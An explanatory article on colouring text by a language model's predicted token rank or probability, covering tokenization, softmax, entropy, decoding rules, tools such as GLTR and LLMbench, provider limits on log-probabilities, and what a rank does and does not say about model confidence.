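# Colouring text by predicted token rank: what it shows about a language model and where it misleads

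## Tokens, next-token probabilities and ranks

A rank display colours each word of a text by its place in a language model's list of likely next words. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "My first attempt at writing a book" to explain a method of text compression. After "My first attempt at", the model's list has "reading" first and "writing" second. The next two words, "a" and "book", each come first in their own lists. *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (Lee, 2022) colours words in patent claims light green for first place, dark green for second to tenth and red for anything lower. In that scheme, "writing" would be dark green, and "a" and "book" would be light green.

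The model predicted the green words well. Rank alone is not enough to conclude that the model was confident, that it handles the text's domain well, that a machine wrote the text, or that a red word is a mistake. To see what else these conclusions require, one has to know how the model produces its ranked list.

The best-known rank display is *GLTR*, which Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built to help people recognise machine-written text. The similar probability display colours each word by the probability the model gave it instead of by its rank.

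The procedure is older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess a passage letter by letter, and wrote under each letter the number of guesses it took to get it right. Of 102 characters, counting spaces, the person got 79 on the first guess, and only eight took more than five. In "there is no reverse on a motorcycle", the first R of "reverse" took fifteen guesses and the V took seventeen, while the four letters after the V took one or two each. A rank display gets the same kind of numbers from a language model's token predictions and shows them as colours.

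### Tokens, vocabulary and context

A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to stay whole, and rare ones are split into pieces. Language models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, traces the error to tokenization, because the model received the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters.

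A model's vocabulary is its complete list of tokens. According to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 had 32,000 entries, Llama 3 had 128,256 and Llama 4 has 202,048, while Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144. Many entries are not English words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) lists word fragments from many languages and scripts, pieces of computer code, emoji, variations of whitespace and control tokens. The ranking at each position in a text includes every entry, so 250th place is better than it sounds. With Gemma 4's vocabulary, it is within the top 0.1 per cent.

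Ranks belong to tokens, so a single word can have several colours. Lee ran a display on a short story about unicorns, using a tokenizer that had learned its vocabulary from patents. The tokenizer split "scientist" into "scient" and "ist", and "herd" into "her" and "d", and each piece got its own rank. The later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the first. Shannon had noticed the same pattern with letters, where wrong guesses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. Two models with different tokenizers also divide the same passage at different points and into different numbers of tokens, so their ranks do not correspond one to one. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, treat these differences in tokenization as a standing obstacle to comparing models.

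The context is all the text the model has before the token it is predicting, including text the user never sees, such as instructions a company places ahead of a chat. A model can use only a limited number of preceding tokens, and within that limit more context generally improves prediction. Shannon found that a person given the 100 preceding letters of a text guessed the next letter correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. Without any preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. The opening words of a passage pasted into a display get their ranks from almost no context, so their colours mean little.

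### From raw scores to probabilities

At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the last step of this computation. By then the network has compressed the whole context into a single list of a few thousand numbers, and each token has its own list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's logit, so a token scores well when its list points in a similar direction to the context's.

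Logits can be any size and can be negative. To turn them into probabilities, which must be positive and sum to one, the model applies the softmax formula. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / [sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary]

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, which sum to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary form the next-token distribution.

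Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give as much probability as possible to the token that actually came next, across a very large body of text. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in that objective refers to the world. A continuation with a high probability is typical of the text the model learned from, but it can still be false.

Real distributions have a much longer tail than three tokens. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) examined the distributions that Llama 3.1 produced on passages of *Hamlet*. The top five or so tokens usually had probabilities of at least 1%, and the first was often close to certain. In many cases the probability then dropped steeply. Beyond that, it fell approximately as a power of the rank, with exponents clustering around 1.8, so doubling the rank divided the probability by about 3.5.

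### Rank, log-probability and entropy

Sort the next-token distribution from most to least likely, and a token's rank is its place in that order. Formally,

rank(x) = 1 + (number of tokens v with p(v) > p(x))

In the toy distribution only A is more likely than B, so B has rank 2. Tokens with equal probabilities share a rank under this definition. Softmax preserves order, so sorting the logits gives the same ranks, and *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) obtains its ranks that way.

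Some programs count ranks from 0 and others from 1. Valmeekam and colleagues count from 0, so they give "writing" rank 1 in the sentence above, although it is second in the list. *DetectLLM* (2023) starts from 1, as the formula here does. The words "high" and "low" cause more confusion. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) uses "low-rank" for the most probable tokens, because their rank numbers are small. Gehrmann and colleagues use "high rank" for the most likely words in one passage and for unlikely words in another. The phrases "near the top" and "far down" avoid this confusion.

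In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text and collected over 18,000 guesses. The people were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, a model from 2020, ranked the actual next token first 56 per cent of the time on the same dataset. A display using GPT-3 would therefore show more than half of an ordinary web page in its rank 1 colour, so a large amount of that colour is normal for prose.

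The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. For B it is ln 0.3, or about −1.20. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more likely the token. Programs use them because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and this product soon becomes unmanageably small. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁵², while their log-probabilities add up to about −120.

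Entropy describes the distribution as a whole. It measures how widely the model has spread its probability before anyone looks at which token came next:

H = −[sum of p(v) × ln p(v) over every token v]

For the toy distribution the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is 1.03 (1.49 bits with logarithms to base 2). The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the probability. The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10, reached when they are equally likely, so 1.03 is close to the maximum. Unlike rank and log-probability, entropy does not depend on whether the next token turns out to be A, B or C.

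### Decoding

At each step, the model outputs the entire distribution, and a separate rule, called the decoding rule, picks a token from it. The model then computes a new distribution with that token added to the context, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. It is simple and repeatable, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens* that it is still widely used. But in longer passages it tends to produce flat text and repetitive loops, because using a likely phrase once can make it even more likely to appear again.

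Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the toy case A would come up half the time, B three times in ten and C twice in ten. Its weakness is the long tail of tens of thousands of tokens, which each have a tiny probability but may together add up to a few per cent. In Aboulalaâ's example the tail adds up to 3 per cent, so over 500 tokens sampling is practically certain to draw from it at least once, and every later token is predicted with that unlikely token in its context.

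Three adjustments control the draw, usually in combination:

- Temperature, written T, divides every logit by T before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution towards the leading token, and values above 1 flatten it.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, and rescales those.

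*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to cut off the unreliable tail without fixing the number of candidates in advance, as top-k does. A top-k limit of 40 keeps 39 implausible tokens after "The capital of France is", but may discard good ones after "The story begins with". Top-p keeps fewer tokens in the first case and more in the second.

Here is what each rule does to the toy distribution, as the chance that it picks each token.

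| Decoding rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

With p = 0.9, the top-p rule would keep all three tokens, because A and B together reach only 0.8. None of the adjustments changes the order of the tokens. They affect how often low-ranked tokens are drawn, and therefore the colours of the resulting text.

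### Generated text and supplied text

A display can colour generated text, which the model has just written, or supplied text, which someone has typed or pasted in. The same colour means something different in each.

Lee's tool lets us compare a patent's wording with the model's own continuation. One of the patent claims describes a vehicle with "an exhaust port and an exhaust duct". The model ranked "duct" first at that position, with a probability of 0.22. When the model wrote its own continuation from the same point, sampling picked "conduit", which ranked fifth. Lee's tool colours "duct" light green because the patent's drafter used the model's top-ranked word. It would colour "conduit" dark green because a random draw happened to pass over four likelier tokens.

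When the text is supplied, the program computes the model's distribution for the first position, finds the actual token's rank in it, adds that token to the context whatever its rank, and moves on to the next position. When the model generates the text, the decoding rule limits which colours can appear. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because every token has rank 1, so the whole text is one colour regardless of its subject. It would be remarkable for a supplied page to be entirely that colour.

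Generated text becomes supplied text once someone pastes it into a display. The display then shows the ranks the text was drawn from only if it uses the same model and the same context. The scoring model, which computes the displayed ranks, may differ from the model that wrote the text. In one of their examples, Gehrmann and colleagues scored text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 with the 117-million-parameter version. Even when the model is the same, the original prompt may be missing, which they name as a possible limitation of their tool. If a model wrote its text after a hidden opening passage, its distribution at each step was different from the one a display computes without that passage. In their preliminary tests, the influence of the hidden passage faded fairly quickly, but they called for a closer study.

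## How a rank display is computed and coloured

To colour a text by rank, a program needs a rule that turns ranks into colours and a scoring model whose full next-token distribution it can read at every position. The calculation takes about ten lines of code. The colour rule matters more than a reader could tell from the finished display, because the same token can be green under one rule and red under another. Full distributions are also hard to get, because the makers of the strongest commercial models have largely stopped returning even part of them.

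### From text to ranks

The program splits the text with the scoring model's own tokenizer, then runs the model once over the whole sequence. One run is enough because a GPT-type model computes its output at each position only from the tokens up to that position. The model outputs a grid of logits with one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary entry. Row 5 holds the scores for every token that could follow token 5, and the program finds where the actual token 6 ranks among them.

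```
tokens = tokenise(text)
logits = scoring_model(tokens)      # one row per position
leave tokens[1] uncoloured          # nothing precedes it
for i = 1 to length(tokens) - 1:
    row    = logits[i]              # scores for what follows token i
    actual = tokens[i + 1]
    rank   = 1 + count(v where row[v] > row[actual])
    colour tokens[i + 1] with bucket(rank)
```

The program can find a token's rank by counting the tokens the model gave a higher probability, without sorting the vocabulary. Some programs put a start-of-text marker before the first token so that the first token also gets a rank, though that rank isn't based on any preceding text.

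Lee's published pseudocode for the patent tool computes the same ranks more slowly. It runs the model separately for each token after the first, with all the preceding tokens as the prompt, so a claim of 300 tokens takes 299 runs. Lee ran these in advance and stored the results, so a user can move through a claim with a slider and see the ten most likely tokens at each position without waiting. Storing the complete distributions for a page of 1,000 tokens would take 262 million entries with a vocabulary the size of Gemma 4's, so a practical tool keeps only the rank, the probability and a few leading candidates.

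### GLTR

GLTR computes three quantities at each position: the probability of the actual token, its rank, and the entropy of the predicted distribution. Gehrmann and colleagues chose probability and rank to test whether the token came from the top of the distribution, and entropy to test whether the model, given the preceding text, put most of the probability on a few tokens.

The main view colours by rank. A token in the top 10 is green, one in the rest of the top 100 is yellow, one in the rest of the top 1,000 is red, and anything further down is purple. Users can change these thresholds. They can also switch to a second overlay, which compares the token's probability with that of the model's first choice:

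ratio(x) = p(x) / [largest p(v) over every token v]

In the toy distribution from the previous section, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The ratio shows differences that the rank colours hide. For example, two tokens that both rank second are both green, even if one was nearly as probable as the top-ranked token and the other was only a hundredth as probable.

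Three histograms above the text show the number of tokens in each colour, the distribution of the ratios, and the distribution of the entropies. When the user hovers over a word, a tooltip lists the model's five most likely tokens with their probabilities, along with the rank and probability of the word in the text. Only the tooltip shows what the model predicted in place of that word.

The public version of GLTR offered two scoring models, GPT-2 and BERT, whose ranks mean different things. Google trained BERT to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. To score a token with BERT, GLTR hides it, gives the model up to 30 words on each side, and finds the hidden token's rank among BERT's candidates. A longer context made only minor differences. To predict "France" in "The capital of France is Paris", a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 receives only "The capital of", so it spreads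 its probability over many countries and cities. BERT also receives "is Paris", which leaves one sensible candidate.

A BERT rank therefore measures how well a word fits its surroundings, including the words that come after it. It does not show whether the word was predictable when it was chosen, and it cannot be used to reconstruct how a model generated text from left to right. It is also slower to compute, because each hidden token needs its own run of the model.

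### Bucket edges, scaling and word pieces

Lee's three colours are based on a typing task. The patent tool simulates an autocomplete menu that lists the model's ten most likely tokens. A light green token is ranked 1, and the user enters it by pressing Tab once. A dark green token is ranked 2 to 10, and the user enters it by pressing the down arrow to reach it and then Tab, or by typing it if that takes fewer keystrokes. A red token is not on the menu, so the user types all of it. Lee limited the menu to ten tokens on the assumption that a longer list would be too much to take in at a glance.

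GLTR shows the model's top ten choices in one green, while Lee's tool uses two greens that distinguish the first choice from the tenth. For lower-ranked tokens, GLTR uses yellow, red and purple, but Lee's tool uses a single red, so the eleventh choice looks the same as the forty-thousandth. A text full of tokens ranked between 11 and 100 would look mildly unusual in GLTR and alarming in Lee's tool.

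Each of GLTR's bucket edges is at ten times the rank of the previous one. This spacing suits the distribution's tail, where probability was roughly proportional to rank to the power −1.8 in the *Hamlet* measurements described earlier, so a tenfold increase in rank corresponds to about a 60-fold drop in probability. Any bucket edge still creates an abrupt colour change where the model's output has no such break. Ranks 10 and 11 get different colours even when their tokens have almost equal probabilities, while ranks 11 and 100 get the same colour.

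A continuous scale avoids the edges, but someone has to decide where it begins and ends. The developer Linus Lee, who is not the author of the patent tool, posted one solution as thesephist (2023). His visualiser for GPT-2 is a probability display. It takes the average log-probability of the tokens in a text and sets the ends of the colour scale 2.5 standard deviations below and above it. Tokens outside that range get the colour of the nearest end. Everything else gets a hue in proportion, from 0, which is red, to 150, which is green:

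hue = 150 × (log-probability − bottom of scale) / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

Suppose a token has a log-probability of −3 (a probability of about 0.05). In a text whose log-probabilities average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the scale runs from −3.5 to 1.5 and the token gets hue 15, which is red. In a harder text with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the same log-probability gets hue 87, a yellowish green. The average always gets hue 75, so a page that GPT-2 predicted very well and a page it predicted very badly are centred on the same colour.

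The visualiser appeared in a video essay that Willison (2023), in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, recommended as a demonstration of how language models work. Its scaling works well for showing variation within one passage but poorly for comparing two, because it removes most of the difference between them. GLTR's fixed thresholds keep that difference.

Lee's tool colours each word piece separately, which is faithful to the model but leaves some words in two colours. A tool that shows one colour per word can multiply the probabilities of the pieces. If "scient" has probability 0.02 and "ist" then has 0.95, the sequence has probability 0.019. Ranks cannot be combined this way. If "scient" ranked 40th and "ist" ranked first, the rank of "scientist" among whole words cannot be calculated from those two numbers, because the model never ranked whole words. A designer can use the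 rank of the first piece or the worst rank among the pieces. Using the worst rank makes long and foreign words look worse than short ones, because each extra piece is another chance of a bad rank.

### From ranks to probabilities

Newer tools mostly show probabilities and entropy instead of ranks. In *Llama-Annotate*, Schultheis and John (2024) present a tool that shows a model's confidence in each token and the alternatives at that position. They suggest using it as a context-aware spellchecker, or to see how a different prompt changes the model's predictions for the same text.

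*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who audit AI systems without programming. The tool colours each token by its probability: dark green for at least 0.8, light green for 0.6 to 0.8, yellow for 0.4 to 0.6, orange for 0.2 to 0.4, and red for below 0.2. Hovering over a token shows its exact log-probability and the leading alternatives.

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a third tool, meant for close reading in the humanities, that shows two models' answers to one prompt side by side. It leaves tokens with a probability above about 70 per cent uncoloured and colours the rest from pale yellow through orange to deep red. Buttons take the reader to the positions with the highest entropy and to those where the chosen token's probability was below 70 per cent. The tool can also draw entropy as a curve along the text or as a three-dimensional landscape.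 When the reader switches the colours on, LLMbench sends the prompt to the model again, this time asking for probabilities. With sampling, the second answer can differ from the first, and the colours then apply to a text the reader has not seen before.

Berry works through one position in detail, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was describing an essay by Italo Calvino and had just written "particularly". Its top candidates for the next token were "the" (15.11 per cent), "through" (13.91), "in" (12.80) and "concerning" (11.76), and sampling picked "concerning". At the same position in its own answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked "and", its top candidate at 49.27 per cent. Here is how the two chosen tokens, and "duct" from the patent claim in the previous section, would look under three of the schemes.

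| Token | Rank | Probability | GLTR | Lee's patent tool | LLM-FACETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 1 | 0.49 | green | light green | yellow |
| "duct" | 1 | 0.22 | green | light green | orange |
| "concerning" | 4 | 0.12 | green | dark green | red |

LLMbench would highlight all three tokens. The rank schemes mark them as well predicted, and the probability schemes mark them as doubtful. Both are correct, because the model had several good candidates at each position and the text used one of the best. A reader who knows only that red means "unexpected" will draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of display.

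Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, go furthest from rank. Their software computes several quantities from each distribution and leaves users to plot them. Besides probability and entropy, it reports surprisal, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed, and varentropy, the variance of surprisal across the distribution:

V = [sum of p(v) × (ln p(v))² over every token v] − H²

In a demonstration, a small model processed the 320-token preamble to the American Declaration of Independence, then the same words in reverse order. Reversing the words raised average entropy from 1.70 to 6.33 and lowered the average probability of the actual token from 0.55 to 0.09.

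When two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, their surprisals are equal and the varentropy is zero. This simple case does not fit Ahmed and colleagues' interpretation of high entropy combined with high varentropy as a model divided between distinct alternatives. Varentropy is large when likely and very unlikely tokens share the probability, for instance when one token has 0.5 and a thousand others divide the rest. A display coloured by varentropy would therefore highlight positions with one likely token and many unlikely ones, and miss some where the top tokens are exactly tied.

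### Which models return the numbers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are free to download, can read the whole distribution. LogitScope works only with such models. For a commercial model that runs on its maker's computers, a display can use only what the programming interface returns, usually the log-probability of the chosen token and a short list of the leading candidates.

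The list is at most 20 tokens long for OpenAI's models, according to a comment in the source code of the AI SDK, a library for calling commercial models. According to the documentation of LangChain, another such library, the range is 1 to 20 for Google's Gemini, and the chosen token may not be the top candidate.

Many of the newest models do not return log probabilities. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort sets how much work a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they cannot supply the log probabilities a display needs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have that setting.

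A permitted request may still fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested four earlier models. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but three gave a server error when the user requested two or more top candidates. Another user later found that requesting 20 candidates worked on GPT-5.4 but not on its smaller version.

Google has also stopped providing log-probabilities for some newer models. Its tutorial on log-probabilities, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt reported that 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The user who started the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting log-probabilities from previews of Gemini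 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until, one day, the API returned a message that these models did not support them.

Anthropic's Claude models did not return log-probabilities when Berry surveyed providers in April 2026. In May, Lucas and colleagues listed OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that did. Berry also counted every Gemini model from 2.0 onwards as returning them, but later reports contradict this, so any such list needs checking model by model.

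A second restriction is that some interfaces can be used to colour only generated text. OpenAI's programming reference, *Create a model response*, provides a place for log-probabilities in the text a model writes but not in the text a user sends. Asking the model to copy out a pasted article would not get round this, because every word of the copy is easy to predict when the article is in the model's context.

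### Below the cut-off

A list of the top 20 tokens is enough for Lee's three colours, since the last boundary between colours is at rank 10. It is too short for GLTR's colours, because a chosen token missing from the list has a rank of at least 21 and could be yellow, red or purple.

The token's own probability narrows this down. Let M be the total probability of the 20 listed tokens. Every unlisted token that ranks above the chosen token x has a higher probability than p(x), and all the unlisted tokens together have only 1 − M to share. Hence

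21 ≤ rank(x) ≤ 20 + (1 − M) / p(x)

If the 20 listed tokens account for 95 per cent of the probability and the chosen token, which is not among them, has a probability of 0.001, its rank is at most 70 and GLTR would colour it yellow. If its probability is 0.00001, the upper limit is 5,020 and the colour can't be determined. The method fails if the interface hides the probability of chosen tokens outside the top 20, as one user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes OpenAI's does.

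The cut-off also affects entropy, which depends on the whole distribution. At the position where Gemini generated "concerning", LLMbench shows an entropy of 2.315 bits and lists five candidates covering 65 per cent of the probability. Rescaling those five to sum to one gives exactly this figure, so it leaves out the other 35 per cent. No unlisted token can be more likely than the fifth candidate, so the true entropy is about 3 bits or more. A figure based on five candidates can never exceed 2.32 bits, however uncertain the prediction. For GPT-4o's "and", the five listed candidates cover almost all the probability, so the omission makes no visible difference. An entropy curve drawn from short lists is therefore accurate where the model has few candidates, but too low where it has many.

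### Why providers restrict access

Companies seldom explain these limits. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, presume that the limits are a defence against two attacks, one that recovers a hidden prompt from the distributions it produces and another that steals part of the model.

The theft exploits the last step of the computation. A model calculates its logits from an internal list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, so tens of thousands of logits cannot vary independently. An outsider with enough logits can work out the list's length and recover the model's final layer, up to a linear transformation.

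Finlayson and colleagues show that a provider still reveals a good deal of information if it publishes only the order of the tokens. The model's short internal list of numbers restricts which orders it can produce. In their small illustration, seven tokens can be arranged in 5,040 ways, but a model with an internal list of three numbers can produce only 352 of them. With a real vocabulary, the share is so small that an order one model produces is almost certainly impossible for every other model, which makes the set of orders a model can produce work as its signature.

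They tested this with Pythia 70M, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They took 100 of its complete rankings and checked mathematically whether other models could have produced them. None could. Even the same model after one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, could not produce any of the 100. They also prove that forging the signature, which means building a different final layer that yields the same rankings, is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems. The signature can be used to check a supposed leak. If the published weights cannot produce the rankings that the company's interface returns, they are not the company's model.

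This sensitivity concerns the exact order of the entire vocabulary. A training step that swaps the 30,000th and 30,001st tokens changes the signature but no colour in GLTR. Short lists are also much less distinctive. Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking they tested to tell the open model Olmo 3 8B from its chat version, so a list of 20 would be too short.

Complete rankings also made it possible to reconstruct Pythia's final layer approximately, but lists of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens were long enough to identify the model and too short to reconstruct the layer. GLTR needs only the order of the top 1,000 tokens, because it colours every lower-ranked token purple. On this evidence, a provider could support all four colours without exposing its final layer, though the experiment did not test whether such lists would reveal hidden prompts.

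Some interfaces let users ban particular tokens, so a user may be able to get ranks without the provider's help. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one can record the model's top token, ban it, and ask again with the same context, revealing the ranking one place at a time. Finding that a single token in the text ranks 500th would take 500 requests.

### When a second model supplies the ranks

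The usual way around this restriction is to score the text with an open model. Gehrmann and colleagues designed GLTR for this use, expecting that text from one large model would still be predictable under another if the decoding rule favoured the most probable tokens. Their expectation concerns the overall pattern of colours, which is what a reader needs to judge authorship. The colour of a single word shows its rank under the scoring model, which may differ from its rank under the model that wrote the text.

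If a commercial model writes an answer by greedy decoding, every token has rank 1 under that model. An open model scoring the same answer will rank some of those tokens second, some thirtieth and a few much lower, so the display will make the text look varied even though the writing model made no unlikely choices. When the scoring model differs from the writing model, a purple word may be a name that the scoring model never learned or an improbable token that the writing model sampled. The display doesn't distinguish between these cases.

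Lee's figures suggest that changing only the scoring model can change many of the colours. On the same 500 patent claims, a version of the patent model with 456 million parameters ranked 73,600 tokens first, while one with 115 million ranked 44,660 first. Switching from the larger to the smaller would therefore reduce the number of light green tokens by about 40%, even though the two models shared their training data and tokenizer. Models from different companies usually share neither, so even the boundaries between tokens may not match.

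The substitute also lacks the company's hidden instructions and any reasoning the writing model did before answering. A phrase that follows directly from a hidden instruction can look like a surprising choice. The user can supply the visible prompt, which helps, but cannot supply the rest.

Berry notes that providers can update a model's weights without changing its name, so returning to the "same" model a few months later may give different probabilities. LLMbench therefore saves the log-probabilities with the text, the model's name, the temperature and the time. This record can still show how the model that wrote the text scored its own words after the provider has replaced it.

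## What a rank says about confidence, and what it leaves out

Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, a token far down the ranking always had a low probability, but a token at the top may have had a high or low one. The colour for rank 1 is therefore weak evidence that the model was confident.

### What a rank guarantees

Take a token x at rank r. By the definition of rank, r − 1 tokens are more likely than x. Counting x itself, that makes r tokens with a probability of at least p(x) each, and together they cannot exceed 1. Hence

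p(x) ≤ 1/r

A token at rank 10 has a probability of at most 0.1, and one at rank 100 at most 0.01. In GLTR, purple starts at rank 1,001, so every purple token has a probability below 0.001. In Lee's patent tool, red starts at rank 11, so every red token has a probability of at most about 0.09. These limits hold for any model and any text. A token with more than half the probability must be at rank 1, because any token ranked above it would also need more than half.

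The same inequality means that the worst possible rank for a token with probability p is 1/p, rounded down. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a tool for comparing BERT's answers to fill-in-the-blank sentences. In a sentence about how exercise makes people feel, BERT gave "better" a probability of 0.296, so "better" ranked third at worst. In a sentence about where to find a snake, it gave "field" a probability of 0.066, so "field" could have ranked anywhere from first to 15th.

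A token's rank puts almost no lower limit on its probability. The first choice must be at least as likely as the average token, so its probability is at least one divided by the size of the vocabulary. For Gemma 4, with 262,144 entries, that minimum is about 0.000004. From rank 2 downwards there is no minimum. If the first choice has a probability of 0.9999, the second has at most 0.0001, and GLTR still colours it green.

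### Equal ranks, unequal probabilities

Two hypothetical positions in a text, one settled and one open, each have only twenty possible tokens. At the settled position, the first choice has a probability of 0.96, the second has 0.022 and the other eighteen have about 0.001 each. At the open position, the probabilities fall in equal steps of 0.001, from 0.0595 for the first choice to 0.0405 for the twentieth.

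| | Settled position | Open position |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at rank 1 | 0.96 | 0.0595 |
| Probability at rank 2 | 0.022 | 0.0585 |
| Probability at rank 10 | 0.001 | 0.0505 |
| Entropy | 0.25 | 2.99 |

If the text uses the model's first choice at both positions, every rank display gives the two tokens the same colour, even though plain sampling would pick the first choice 96% of the time at the settled position and 6% of the time at the open one. GLTR's second overlay also shows them as the same, because it divides a token's probability by that of the first choice, which gives 1 in both cases.

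The open position also shows the reverse problem, where words with similar probabilities get different colours. Its tenth choice is 85 per cent as likely as its first, but Lee's tool colours the first light green and the tenth dark green. The eleventh choice, at 0.0495, is red. A reader might take the red to mean that the word had almost no chance, when it was nearly as likely as any other.

The patent text has a real example of such a token, "duct", which ranked first with a probability of 0.22. Plain sampling would choose a different token 78% of the time, and Lee's model chose "conduit", which ranked fifth. The tokens ranked second to fifth had a combined probability of at most 0.78, so "conduit" could have had up to a quarter of that, 0.195, which is almost as much as "duct". The text continued fluently, describing a cooling system connected to the exhaust port.

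A text compression experiment gives a rough measure of how much information the probabilities add to the ranks. Valmeekam and colleagues used LLaMA-7B to convert about a million tokens of text derived from Wikipedia into ranks. Anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly by picking the token at the recorded rank at each step. Compressing the ranks with zlib, a standard compression program, took 1.08 bits per character. Encoding the text with arithmetic coding, which uses the model's probabilities directly, took 0.71.

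Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token of probability p. The top-ranked token takes 0.06 bits at the settled position and 4.07 at the open one, but its rank is 1 in both cases. Part of the gap between 1.08 and 0.71 arises because zlib is not the best possible coder for a list of ranks, so the experiment overstates the information lost by keeping only ranks.

Designers accept the loss of probability information because ranks are easier to read. Coscia and Endert let users sort predictions by rank because, they argue, distinct steps make differences between prompts easier to interpret than continuous probabilities do. Their tool also sizes each word by its probability, so readers can see both rank and probability.

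### Which quantity answers which question

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How many tokens were more likely than this one? | Rank |
| How often would plain sampling produce this token here? | Probability |
| How open was the choice before any token was picked? | Entropy |

None of them answers whether the text is true.

Entropy is a property of the position, not of the word, because the same word can appear at an open position in one sentence and a settled one in the next. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* before they assign entropies to words. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the token in the text is likely. At the settled position, where the entropy is only 0.25, a text could contain a token with a probability of 0.001.

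Rank and entropy together say more than either does alone. Entropy is a weighted average of −ln p over all the tokens, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member, which here belongs to the first choice. So

probability of the first choice ≥ exp(−H)

A rank 1 token at a position with an entropy of 0.25 therefore has a probability of at least 0.78.

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving mathematics competition problems. Slightly more than half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the first choice had a probability of at least 0.99. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, so at four positions in five the first choice had more than half the probability. In text like this, the rank 1 colour usually means that the model was confident. The exceptions are concentrated in the remaining fifth, and a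 rank display does not show which tokens they are.

### Pieces of words

Many of the near-certain tokens only finish a word. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times and examined the hundred with the lowest averages. These were often word endings, fragments of computer code or parts of mathematical expressions. *HTPO* (2026) also reports low entropy for tokens that complete a word.

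Suppose the tokenizer splits a rare surname into four pieces. The model gives the first piece a probability of 0.01 and each later piece, given the ones before it, 0.99. The last three tokens are then at rank 1, and the average probability of all four is about 0.75, but the probability of the whole name is 0.01 × 0.99³, or slightly under 0.01. Most of this unlikely name is coloured as predictable, so a passage full of split names and technical terms can look more predictable than its whole words were.

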